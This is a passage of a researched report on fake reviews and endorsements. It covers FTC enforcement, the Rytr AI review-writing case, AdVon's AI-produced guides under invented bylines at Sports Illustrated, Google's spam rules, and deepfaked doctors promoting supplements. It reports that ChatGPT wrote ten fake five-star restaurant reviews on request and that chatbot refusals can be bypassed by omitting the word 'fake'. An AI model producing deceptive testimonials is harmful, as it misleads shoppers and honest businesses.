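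In May 2023, the company also hired a contractor to operate automated Facebook and Instagram profiles that posed as real people, commented on its posts and replied to other users. Stelmach told the contractor to use VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, so that Facebook would not notice. By October he was complaining that the platforms had suspended almost 50 bots in a week and that people could tell they were not real. The contractor replied that it had bought 156 accounts and made about 20 itself, and that 97 of these 176 were still working, which was the ratio it had expected. It said ChatGPT was writing the comments and only about 15 in 100 were getting flagged. Some of the comments described customers' experiences with the products.

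So Facebook and Instagram had removed close to half of the bots within about five months, but the buyer and the contractor carried on. This fits the earlier calculation that catching half of all fakes doesn't stop someone whose only penalty is losing the fake.

The FTC could apply its new rule to only a small part of TruHeight's conduct. The rule covers conduct from October 21, 2024, and TruHeight seems to have stopped soon after. The two counts under the rule concern the staff-written reviews and the 10% discounts on its website, over a period that may have lasted only a few weeks. The FTC challenged the free products, the reimbursed Amazon reviews and the bots under Section 5. Using the bots today would probably break the rule in two ways, because a comment by an invented customer is a fake testimonial, and the rule's definition of fake influence includes bot-generated comments.

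The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2026, imposes a $4 million judgment. The FTC suspended all but $750,000 of it because the company and its founders could not afford the full amount. The company's sales since 2020 ran to millions of dollars. The payment also settles the false height claims, so the share for the reviews is unknown.

The $4 million is apparently not a civil penalty, because the FTC settled the case administratively and needs a federal court to impose penalties under the rule. But the order binds the founders as well as the company. It forbids them to invent reviewers or pay for reviews that must express a particular opinion, and each violation could cost up to $53,088. The threat of a large fine is therefore more credible for any future fake reviews than it was for the several thousand they already produced.

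### The other US cases

By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. The FTC accused the company of making false promises about earnings and of violating the rule by using testimonials from its own employees without disclosing that they were employees. The FTC later secured a settlement that bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and credit repair. It had also charged NextMed, a telehealth company that sold weight-loss programs, over fake reviews, but apparently not under the rule, given DLA Piper's count.

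On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that it did not name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* called them the first public enforcement action under the rule, but the Growth Cave case came earlier. In the published template, FTC staff say they have "reason to believe" the recipient has broken the rule. The sample accusation is that a company paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family. References to "multi-office practice groups" suggest that some recipients were medical, dental or legal practices. Each recipient had five business days to explain what it would do.

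The letters cost the recipients nothing, but they may help the FTC get civil penalties later, which require it to prove knowledge. They include the full text of the rule and arrive by courier, so a company that carries on afterward could hardly claim that it didn't know.

Publishing.com's $1.5 million settlement, announced in April 2026, partly concerned customer testimonials. According to GRC Report's *FTC Finalizes $1.5 Million Settlement With Publishing.com Over Alleged Deceptive Earnings Claims*, the company offered incentives for positive testimonials without making that clear to prospective customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Publishing.com With False Earnings Claims, Illusory Refund Guarantees* notes that the FTC brought the charge about undisclosed connections under Section 5, not under the fake reviews rule. The rule's text would lead one to expect this, and the case suggests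 that the FTC would also have to use Section 5 against an affiliate who hides a commission.

In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, after the FTC notified the department of the case. They sued under the rule, Section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. They are seeking civil penalties, so the case could show for the first time how courts count fake reviews.

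| Case | Consumer Review Rule invoked? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NextMed (2025) | No | Final FTC order |
| Growth Cave | Yes, over employees' testimonials | Ban from two lines of business |
| Ten unnamed companies (December 2025) | Yes, as a warning | No payment |
| Publishing.com (April 2026) | No | $1.5 million |
| TruHeight (April to August 2026) | Yes, for website reviews and discounts | $750,000 of a $4 million judgment |
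| Premium Home Service (May 2026) | Yes | Lawsuit seeks civil penalties |

All the named defendants sold their own products or services, and none was an affiliate paid by commission. The FTC didn't have to find an anonymous faker in any of these cases, because a company with a website and a bank account was behind the reviews. Most of the cases also involved other deception, such as false earnings or health claims, which may be what first drew the FTC's attention.

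### Fines without a lawsuit in the UK

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able since April 2025 to decide that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The firm can appeal. The Act bans writing or commissioning fake reviews. It also bans reviews that conceal an incentive, so the CMA can directly fine firms for a practice that the US rule mostly leaves to Section 5.

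The bigger difference is that a US website that merely hosts fake reviews is exempt from the rule's ban, while a British one must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The fines reflect this difference. British fines can reach 10% of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of £5 million risks at most £500,000, roughly the US maximum for a dozen violations. A small company with thousands of fake reviews therefore has more to fear on paper from the US, but 10% of turnover is an enormous sum for a company the size of Amazon.

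The CMA's best-known results on reviews came under the older law, which gave it no power to fine. After investigations that began in 2021, Google signed formal commitments in January 2025 and Amazon in June. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that use fake reviews. Amazon agreed to penalize sellers who inflate their ratings, including with bans, which He et al. had not seen it do in 2020. When its new powers began, the CMA said it would spend the first three months helping firms comply with the ban on fake reviews before enforcing it. In November 2025, it opened its first eight investigations under those powers, which were about pricing and sales tactics.

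## Rytr: the case against an AI review-writing tool

The Consumer Review Rule covers people who create, sell, buy or spread fake reviews. In September 2024, a few weeks before the rule took effect, the FTC acted against a company that supplied a tool for writing reviews. Rytr, a Delaware company, sold an AI writing assistant with 43 options for emails, blog posts, advertisements and other texts, including one for reviews. The FTC banned Rytr from offering that option, but a year later it withdrew the ban and declared that the company had not broken the law.

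### From two words to a finished review

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr introduced its "Testimonial & Review" option in April 2021. The user chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "critical" and a level of creativity, typed in keywords or a title, and received up to three versions of a review to copy. One user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a thrilled owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

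Rytr had a limited free version. For $9 a month, a subscriber got 100,000 characters, enough for about 400 reviews the length of the dog shampoo review. Unlimited text cost $29 a month.

Some subscribers used the review option heavily. The FTC counted 24 who had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, 114 who had generated more than 1,000, and 630 who had generated more than 100. One produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of nearly one a minute. At $29 a month, that is about 13 reviews for a cent. A third, who signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

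These counts are better evidence of how customers used the tool than the sample reviews are. McDowell and Gorecki (2024), in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, wrote that the FTC's own investigators had created the samples. The complaint attributes them only to "a user".

### The FTC's two theories

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied its customers with the means to deceive. This theory, known as "means and instrumentalities" liability, goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its clothes as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because its retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible because it had given those retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

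The FTC also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC argued that Rytr's tool was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", that shoppers would waste money because they could not recognize the fakes, and that honest businesses would lose sales.

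Both theories relied on the allegation that the tool had practically no legitimate use. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service dedicated to, or promoted for, writing reviews or testimonials. It could keep its other 42 options.

### Why two commissioners dissented

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans among the FTC's five commissioners, voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson began by saying that Rytr had made no false statement to anyone. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally used the "means" theory against two kinds of supplier. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as mislabeled art or punch boards for illegal lotteries. Others wrote misleading marketing material for people further down the chain to repeat, as the organizers of pyramid schemes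 do.

Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool was neither, because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. If a possible illegal use were enough, the FTC could also ban pencils, printers and word processors. He cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Betamax video recorders, which held that selling them did not violate copyright law because they had substantial lawful uses, even though people could use them to copy broadcasts illegally.

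Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to break the law. One of the precedents was LeadClick, in which the network was liable for its affiliates' deception only because it knew about it. The FTC had itself accepted this principle earlier in 2024, when it removed a "means" provision from a rule against impersonating businesses and government after commenters warned that it would punish unwitting suppliers. It then proposed a new version that required knowledge.

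Ferguson conceded that the case might have been justified if the tool had no legitimate use, but he saw no evidence of that. He also raised free speech, arguing that the same theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) focused on unfairness. She argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of these reviews. She also argued that the FTC had treated drafts as finished reviews, although a company that expected customers to post them blindly would have had little reason to offer three versions to compare. In her view, even an invented detail could help an honest customer, since someone who read that the shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that their dog was actually shedding more and say so in the review.

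Holyoak also noted that Rytr did not sell unlimited reviews separately, because the $29 plan covered all 43 options. She warned that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject, while other companies change their behavior for fear of being the next target.

### A 20-year ban that lasted one year

The FTC proposed the order on September 25, 2024, and took comments until early November. It finalized the order without changes on December 16, by a vote of three to two. In its replies to commenters, the FTC (2024) told industry critics that the case was limited to its facts and that merely offering to generate reviews was not necessarily illegal. It rejected a proposal from the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups to make Rytr restrict prompts clearly written to produce reviews in bulk.

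President Trump took office the following month, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2-0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The only commissioners were Ferguson, now the chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first FTC action to implement the plan.

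The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means to deceive. The commissioners found that Rytr's case fitted none of them.

| When a supplier can be liable | Earlier example | Why Rytr did not qualify, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers | A manufacturer's misleading list prices, repeated by retailers | Rytr created no such material, though its customers might have |
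| Its product is inherently deceptive | Punch boards for illegal lotteries | The tool could produce an editable first draft of an honest review |
| It knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law | A clockmaker that let another firm use its famous name, knowing the firm was misleading buyers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any published fake review |

The FTC now found that the complaint's unfairness claim showed neither actual nor likely injury and ignored the benefits of a new tool.

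The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim that the original complaint acknowledged honest uses. The FTC bases this claim on a passage describing a service that generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". In context, that passage was an accusation, and the same complaint alleged that the tool had next to no legitimate use.

In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters, its director of AI and privacy, called the decision "a green light for scammers". This is too strong, because people who post fake reviews are still breaking the law. The FTC announced its ten warning letters about fake reviews roughly 30 minutes after canceling the order, according to *Rewriting Rytr*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith. But the description does fit companies that sell the writing tools, which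 now have much less to fear from the FTC.

### Could anyone use the tool honestly?

Rytr's form accepted keywords and phrases, although Consumer Reports (2024), which supported the case, argued that customers could not add their own details. A dog owner could type in "less shedding, hard to rinse out", then delete whatever the software had made up. Consumer Reports also argued, more convincingly, that the tool would save an honest customer little work once they had replaced the invented details with real ones.

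Truth in Advertising (2024), a nonprofit that monitors marketing, argued that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr advertised to companies and marketers instead. This is persuasive about who would subscribe for the reviews alone, but less so about people who were already paying for help with emails, because the review option cost them nothing extra.

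The FTC did not disclose how many people used the review option, or how many of them generated only one or two reviews. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. If all of it came from subscriptions, Rytr had at least 10,900 paying customers, since the most expensive plan cost $348 a year. The 630 who generated more than 100 reviews would be at most about 6% of paying customers. The 24 heaviest users generated at least 240,000 reviews, the number that 48,000 honest customers would write at five each. So it is quite possible that most of the reviews were fake even though most users of the option were honest.

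Comparing the tool to a pencil or a word processor is also imperfect, because neither invents details such as a dog's shinier coat. Consumer Reports preferred to compare Rytr with Qchex, the check-processing company in one of the precedents for LeadClick. That comparison is closer, but Qchex delivered the checks it created, while Rytr's customers had to post the reviews themselves.

### The missing evidence

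The FTC did not identify any published review that Rytr's software had written. It knew the names of some of the businesses that subscribers had generated reviews for, including garage door repair companies in 13 cities. It could have searched those businesses' review pages for matching text, but the complaint doesn't mention any such search.

Consumer Reports correctly replied that Section 5 also covers practices that are merely likely to cause injury. It is hard to see why anyone would generate 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month except to publish them. The FTC's original unfairness case was therefore stronger than the dissents claimed.

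The case was weaker on the "means" theory. Both sides roughly agreed that this theory requires the supplier to know, or have reason to know, of the deception. Consumer Reports thought Rytr's records were enough, especially those of the subscriber whose email address matched the business under review. In 2025 the FTC answered that the records showed only that customers had generated reviews. LeadClick's employees had read the fake news pages and suggested edits, but the FTC never alleged that anyone at Rytr had looked at what its heaviest users were doing. The standard therefore gives software companies, like affiliate networks, a reason to avoid looking at what their users do.

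The FTC could probably have brought a better case by matching published reviews to the most heavily used accounts, asking who at Rytr knew about them, and demanding a limit on volume instead of a ban. Consumer Reports thought Rytr should at least have limited how many reviews a user could generate for the same product. With a limit of 20 reviews a month, the subscriber with the replica handbags would have needed 163 years to generate the same number of reviews, while few honest customers would notice the limit.

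### Why a ban on one tool changes little

Rytr had already dropped the review option by the day before the FTC announced the case, so the order took nothing off the market. At most, the order could have discouraged other companies from selling similar tools.

The order could not have made fake reviews much harder to write. In 2024, Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for "ten fake five star reviews" of Ruta, a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, and ChatGPT wrote all ten, praising particular dishes, the decor and the service. The contractor who ran TruHeight's bots also used ChatGPT to write their comments. SIIA (2024), a software industry association that opposed the case, pointed out that customers could write a fictitious review just as easily with Rytr's "Email" option, which the order did not cover.

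Consumer Reports thought there was a strong case for makers of general chatbots to do something about requests for fake reviews. It also recognized that their position differed from Rytr's, because anticipating every misuse is harder for them and restrictions could block useful requests. If a chatbot refuses to write "fake" reviews, users can easily get around this by leaving out the word. The request then looks the same as one from a customer who really ate at Ruta, and the chatbot can't check. A request for ten reviews of the same restaurant by ten different diners is much easier to recognize, so the Consumer Federation of America's proposal about bulk prompts would probably have done more good than the ban.

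### Who is liable when a chatbot writes the review

A business that posts or buys fake reviews of its own products is liable under US law, whichever software produced the text. The title of Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) refers to this change in the target of enforcement. In the dissent, Ferguson wrote that the law should treat people who cheat with AI no differently than if they had used "quill and parchment". In a speech two days later, Ferguson (2024) listed false endorsements made with deepfakes among the abuses that concern the FTC.

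Rytr's records showed which accounts had generated thousands of reviews and for which businesses. One account used an email address that matched the business. Records like these from the makers of writing tools could help investigators find the subscribers and support cases against them, even if Rytr did nothing illegal.

A tool maker could still be liable in the situations listed in the FTC's 2025 order, most likely for continuing to serve a customer after learning that the customer publishes fake reviews. The maker of a general-purpose model, with millions of users, would rarely know that about a particular user. Reed Smith expects companies under investigation to use the FTC's list to argue that their own conduct falls outside it. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges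 unfairness. No court has ruled on either version of the FTC's position, because Rytr first settled and then agreed to the order's withdrawal. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and are not bound by the withdrawal.

The FTC still acts against companies that mislead the buyers of their AI products, as it did with Workado's detector. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. The FTC charged the firms with deceiving their own customers about the service, so the case did not depend on how those customers used it.

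## Sports Illustrated's product reviews by invented authors

AdVon Commerce, a marketing contractor, reached readers more easily than Rytr's customers, who had to find somewhere to post the reviews they generated. Established newspapers and magazines ran AdVon's product reviews on their own websites. In November 2023, the technology news site Futurism reported that some of the people credited with writing those reviews for the American magazine Sports Illustrated did not exist.

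Sports Illustrated published articles under the name Drew Ortiz, whose author biography said he spent most weekends camping, hiking or visiting his parents' farm. One of them warned that volleyball is tricky to take up "without an actual ball to practice with". Futurism found no trace of Ortiz outside the magazine and found his portrait for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. In the summer of 2023, his profile page began redirecting to that of Sora Tanaka, a "fitness guru" whose portrait came from the same site. Tanaka was later replaced by an author with no picture. Each time, the old articles got the new author's name, with no note to readers.

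The articles were buying guides that earned commissions through affiliate links. They eventually carried a notice that a third party had created them without the magazine's editorial staff, but it did not mention that the authors were invented. Futurism found the same kind of author at TheStreet, a financial news site with the same publisher, the Arena Group. One had an AI-generated face, was presented as a first-grade teacher and gave advice on personal finance.

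### What the publisher and AdVon replied

Arena deleted the profiles after Futurism asked about them. It then said the reviews came from AdVon, which had assured Arena that people wrote and edited all of them. AdVon had its writers use pen names, which Arena called "actions we don't condone", according to PBS. Arena ended the partnership but did not explain the portraits. The magazine's union said it was horrified.

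The evidence that AI wrote the Sports Illustrated reviews is strong but circumstantial. A person involved in producing the articles told Futurism that AI had written them. AdVon later admitted using AI for some publishers, but not for Sports Illustrated. As proof, its lawyer supplied editing histories, one of which showed a 2,200-word volleyball review appearing in five minutes. The lawyer suggested that the writer had pasted it in from another program, but AdVon did not provide the original draft's history. Futurism also obtained a December 2022 training video in which AdVon's system listed "AI" as the source of a Yoga Journal article by Damon Ward, another of Sports Illustrated's invented authors.

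Whether AI wrote the reviews matters less than the dispute suggests. A Santa Clara University commentary on the affair treated the synthetic-sounding prose as the lesser problem and the fake authors as the real ethical failure. Even if a freelancer had written every word, readers would still have been trusting the judgment of an outdoorsman who did not exist. The US ban on invented endorsers, which took effect a year later, applies whether a person or AI wrote the text.

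Arena fired three executives in early December 2023 and its CEO, Ross Levinsohn, a few days later. *Sports Illustrated publisher fires its CEO* (Morris, 2023) noted that the announcement did not mention the AI affair. In January 2024, Arena missed a $3.75 million payment to Authentic Brands Group, which owns the Sports Illustrated name, and Authentic revoked its license. That triggered a $45 million fee, according to Ministry of Sport. Arena laid off most of the magazine's unionized staff, and its shares, worth about $10 a year earlier, fell below $1. Minute Media, another sports publisher, took over the magazine in March.

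The invented authors probably did not cause most of this. According to Axios' *Sports Illustrated mess spells trouble for the Arena Group* (2024), Arena's executives withheld the payment to gain leverage over Authentic, and Arena had already laid off staff in early 2023.

### Renting out a place in Google's results

Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of the site it appears on. An unknown website's guide to exercise equipment may therefore rank far below a similar guide on a famous magazine's site. In AdVon's business model, the publisher supplied its reputation, AdVon supplied the guides, and commissions paid both companies.

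*The chum king behind those AI articles*, a 2024 investigation by The Verge, describes a sales presentation by an employee of SellerRocket, which offers Amazon sellers coverage in product guides. The employee showed that Damon Ward's article on ab rollers ranked high on Google. SellerRocket charged a fee when such an article went live and another every month afterward. Futurism reported that AdVon's two founders also ran SellerRocket, and an AdVon worker said SellerRocket's clients "always took priority". Sellers could therefore be paying for a place in a guide that looked independent, on top of the commission on each sale. The guides disclosed the commissions but not any such fees.

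Simple arithmetic shows why volume pays. Suppose 1,000 people read a guide and ten of them buy a $40 product on which Amazon pays 4%. The guide earns $16, or 1.6 cents per reader. AdVon at first paid its writers a few cents a word. At three cents, a 2,200-word guide costs $66 and needs 4,125 readers to break even. If software writes the draft and an editor tidies it for $5, the guide needs about 310 readers. In the earlier profit formula, the magazine's name raises the number of views and AI cuts the production cost.

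The contractor gains from every extra guide and risks little, because its own name isn't on the page. The publisher risks its reputation, but Arena was only licensing the Sports Illustrated name, paying Authentic $15 million a year for the right to publish the magazine, according to the Stamford Advocate (2024). A licensee on a fixed fee has a strong reason to earn what it can from the name now, and a weaker one to protect its value for the next licensee. The journalists whose work had built the reputation had no say but shared in the embarrassment.

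### How AdVon made its articles

In May 2024, Futurism published a longer investigation of AdVon by Maggie Harrison Dupré, which Nieman Lab excerpted. She found articles by the company's invented authors in more than 20 newspapers owned by McClatchy, including the Miami Herald. McClatchy deleted hundreds of articles under at least 14 such names and moved to end its contract with AdVon. The Los Angeles Times and Outside, the owner of Yoga Journal, told her they had already dropped AdVon because its work was poor. A video of AdVon's system appeared to show tens of thousands of articles for more than 150 publishers.

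Another video showed how the company could produce that many. A manager typed the headline "Best Bicycles for Kids", added links to Amazon products and clicked a series of buttons, and AdVon's software, called MEL, wrote everything else. If the text made no sense, workers generated it again. Former writers said AdVon paid them less than before to correct MEL's drafts in detail, then let them go.

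Nobody tried the products, and one former worker told The Verge that the job was rewriting Amazon's product listings. A guide to weightlifting belts in a Tacoma newspaper included advice on belts that hold up trousers. Five microwave reviews in a South Carolina paper said readers could use aluminum foil in the oven, which is dangerous in a microwave. After journalists at Gannett, the publisher of USA Today, complained about reviews published there, AdVon replaced some invented names with those of real people, at least two of whom appeared to be relatives of its chief executive.

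### Google's rules against mass production and borrowed reputation

Early in 2023, Levinsohn told The Wall Street Journal that Arena would not "crank out AI content" because Google would penalize it. In March 2024, Google made its policy more specific with two new spam rules, both of which AdVon's work plausibly broke. The first bans "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings without helping users, whether a person or a machine writes them. The second bans "site reputation abuse", which means publishing a third party's pages on a trusted site to exploit that site's ranking.

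Since May 2024, Google has enforced the reputation rule through manual actions, penalties that a human reviewer applies to the offending part of a site. At first, publishers could defend a section by showing that they oversaw it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed that defense in November, on the grounds that no amount of involvement by the publisher changed the nature of the practice. Google added that affiliate links and freelance writers do not break the rule by themselves.

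The same announcement said that when part of a site differs sharply from the rest, Google's systems may evaluate that part independently. It then no longer benefits from the main site's reputation, but this mechanism is separate from a penalty.

### What happened to publishers' traffic

Operations much bigger than AdVon used the same model. An outside company, in which Forbes held only a minority stake, ran Forbes Advisor, a personal finance and product comparison section on the Forbes site. The content strategist Lars Lofgren estimated the outside company's revenue at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to PPC Land.

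*From 23.6M to 11K* (Halevi, 2026) tracked several such sections by their monthly visits from US searches, as estimated by the company Ahrefs.

| Section | Peak | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes Advisor | 23.6 million | 2.28 million | −90% |
| Strategist (New York magazine) | 3.82 million | 662,000 | −83% |
| CNN Underscored | 3.2 million | 1.26 million | −61% |
| Wirecutter (New York Times) | 15.9 million | 8.04 million | −49% |

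At their lowest, Forbes Advisor had about 11,000 visits a month and CNN Underscored had fewer than 1,000. Two other sites closed. These estimates count only visits from searches, so total readership may have fallen less. According to EMARKETER's *Google updates rules on product-review site rankings in search*, The Wall Street Journal reported that traffic to sites such as CNN Underscored was more than 25% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier.

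The reputation penalty can't explain all of these losses. Wirecutter and the Strategist, which Futurism held up as examples of affiliate reviewing done well, lost half or more of their search visits, yet neither is among the penalized sections that Press Gazette listed in November 2024. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Forbes Advisor and CNN Underscored fell sharply in late September 2024, two months before those penalties. *The Rise, Fall, and Recovery of Forbes Advisor (Study)*, from the marketing software company BuzzStream, attributes the Forbes drop to a manual action, but PPC Land reported at the time that the changes looked algorithmic and that Google had said they were unrelated to the policy.

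Google's separate assessment of site sections is a likelier cause. Nieman Lab quoted an Adweek report that CNN Underscored lost visibility while CNN.com did not, as one would expect if Google had stopped crediting the section with the main site's reputation. The November penalties then hit some of the same sections again, including Forbes Advisor and CNN Underscored.

### Publishers' objections and the EU inquiry

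Publishers and their advisers complained that the November penalties came days before Black Friday, when affiliate income is among its highest of the year. Forbes stopped hiring freelancers for its product review section, Forbes Vetted, and an editor blamed Google's policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Fires Freelancers Over Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2024). Google had said that freelance work was allowed, but some genuine reviewers may have lost their jobs because of a rule aimed at contractors like AdVon.

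HouseFresh, a small review site that tests products itself, argued that large publishers were flooding search results with recommendations for products nobody had tested. When a Nieman Lab writer checked, HouseFresh ranked 60th in the results, far below magazines such as Better Homes & Gardens.

The European Commission sided with the publishers and, in November 2025, opened an investigation of the policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies may treat businesses that depend on them. Companies that breach the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission objected that Google was demoting news sites for carrying content from commercial partners, which the Commission considered a common and legitimate way to earn money.

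Google gave way on part of this in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy have had no effect on searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may still separate the section from the main site there, so that it gradually comes to rank on its own merits. The penalties continue elsewhere. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) noted that Google did not say in its notice that the investigation was over.

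Calling the change a "repeal" overstates it. If separation caused much of the 2024 collapse, the measure Google has kept in Europe is more effective than the more visible one it gave up. But separation is neither automatic nor immediate, so a section full of invented reviewers could keep earning commissions from European readers for some time.

### Did the ranking penalty deter anyone?

Google's new rules did not end AdVon's best-known contracts. Arena dropped the company after press coverage, just over three months before Google announced the rules. McClatchy acted after a reporter asked questions, and Outside and the Los Angeles Times left because of quality.

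A manual action is a serious threat to publishers that depend on search. It can hit a whole section, so one batch of fake reviews endangers the income from every honest guide beside it, much as a platform's power to freeze an entire account does. But it does not take back commissions already earned, and a contractor with 150 clients can survive losing a few. The practice has also continued. PPC Land cites Clickout Media, the subject of a 2026 Press Gazette investigation, as an example of a company that buys news brands and fills them with gambling links.

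A ranking penalty also does not affect traffic from outside ordinary search results. Gannett described AdVon's pages as "arbitrage marketing efforts", in which it bought search advertisements and earned money from people who clicked them. Demoting those pages would not have stopped the advertisements.

Google now tells its reviewers to consider a page's design, quality and stated authorship, and whether the same text appears on other sites. No single factor is decisive. The reviewers don't check whether an endorsement is true either, so a review with original text, an invented author and the magazine's usual layout could pass even if nobody had touched the product.

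Since 2025, honest review sites have had other problems. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, said in a court filing that its affiliate revenue had fallen by more than a third since late 2024, as Google's AI-written summaries spread to about 20% of searches that link to its content (webhosting.today, 2026). Some publishers' Amazon commission rates have also roughly halved. Google has extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but the loss of readers hurts expensive work most. In the earlier example, a guide with 1,000 readers loses $50 if a freelancer wrote it and still makes $11 if software did.

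## Deepfaked doctors selling supplements: Wellness Nest and Rosabella

Some promoters of dietary supplements rely on the authority of doctors, much as AdVon's product guides relied on the reputation of newspapers and magazines. Some use deepfakes, AI-altered or AI-generated footage of real people, which can turn a professor's conference speech into an advertisement for a menopause remedy. Others use an AI-generated endorser in a white coat who doesn't resemble any particular person.

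By August 2023, Media Matters, a US media watchdog, was reporting on deepfaked doctors selling health products on TikTok. The New York Times has since found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and influencers promoting supplements, many apparently aimed at older women, according to beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. McEvoy reports in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* that some had fake credentials and staged offices.

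These two cases show how hard it is to establish who is responsible for deepfaked endorsements. Wellness Nest denies any connection to the accounts that post deepfakes with links to its shop. A competitor accuses the company behind Rosabella of directing the people who made the AI doctors promoting the brand.

### Six weeks to remove one deepfake account

On August 11, 2025, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, reports that someone had altered footage of his talk at a Public Health England conference and his appearance before a parliamentary committee that May so that he seemed to be discussing the menopause, which is not his field.

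In the most popular clip, he explained "thermometer leg", supposedly the habit of sticking one leg out from under the blanket on hot nights. He then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company, said that women he worked with often slept better within weeks, and pointed viewers to the link in his profile. The same account had posted eight clips of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, and a crude one in which a Russian economist spoke in both American and British accents.

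| Who complained to TikTok | What TikTok did |
|---|---|
| The university, after August 11 | Found no violation |
| Taylor-Robinson and his children | Replied a couple of days later that the clips broke its rules, and limited their reach but left them up |
| Full Fact, on September 24 | Banned the account permanently |

The account stayed up for at least 44 days after the colleague's email. TikTok blamed a moderation error. By the time of the ban, the thermometer leg clip had more than 365,000 views and 2,878 bookmarks. One commenter wrote that it described exactly what she was going through, and the wife of one of Taylor-Robinson's friends almost believed it until her daughter told her it was fake. Full Fact does not say how many of the views came after TikTok limited the clip's reach, so the effect of that limit is unclear.

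The clip may have earned somebody about $730, based on its 365,000 views and the cautious figures in the first section's example of one order per 5,000 views and $10 per order. The real amount could be lower because viewers had to open the profile to find the link. Wellness Nest's payment schedule is not public, but a merchant that followed Awin's advice and approved commissions after 37 days would have approved one from August 11 on September 17, a week before Full Fact wrote to TikTok.

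### How the other platforms responded

Full Fact found similar clips on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X that had links to Wellness Nest or were on accounts named after it. They appeared to show the late television doctor Michael Mosley, the sleep scientist Matthew Walker and the podcaster Mel Robbins, among others.

Google, which owns YouTube, added "altered or synthetic content" labels to the videos on the account Full Fact had flagged. Viewers of a labeled video can see that the doctor is fake, but the sales pitch stays in place. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, including posts that promote miracle cures. When Full Fact published its report on December 5, it could see no action against the Facebook and Instagram accounts it had reported, even though it works with Meta on its fact-checking program. X had not replied.

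TikTok did remove another set of clips after Full Fact contacted it. They showed four American academics, including the Stanford pain specialist Sean Mackey, who had confirmed that the clips were fake. Karan Rajan, a British doctor, exposed a deepfake of himself in his own video. The fake used a real podcast interview to sell a moringa leaf supplement through a TikTok advertisement, and the account behind it has since disappeared, according to EBU Spotlight's *Deepfake epidemic*.

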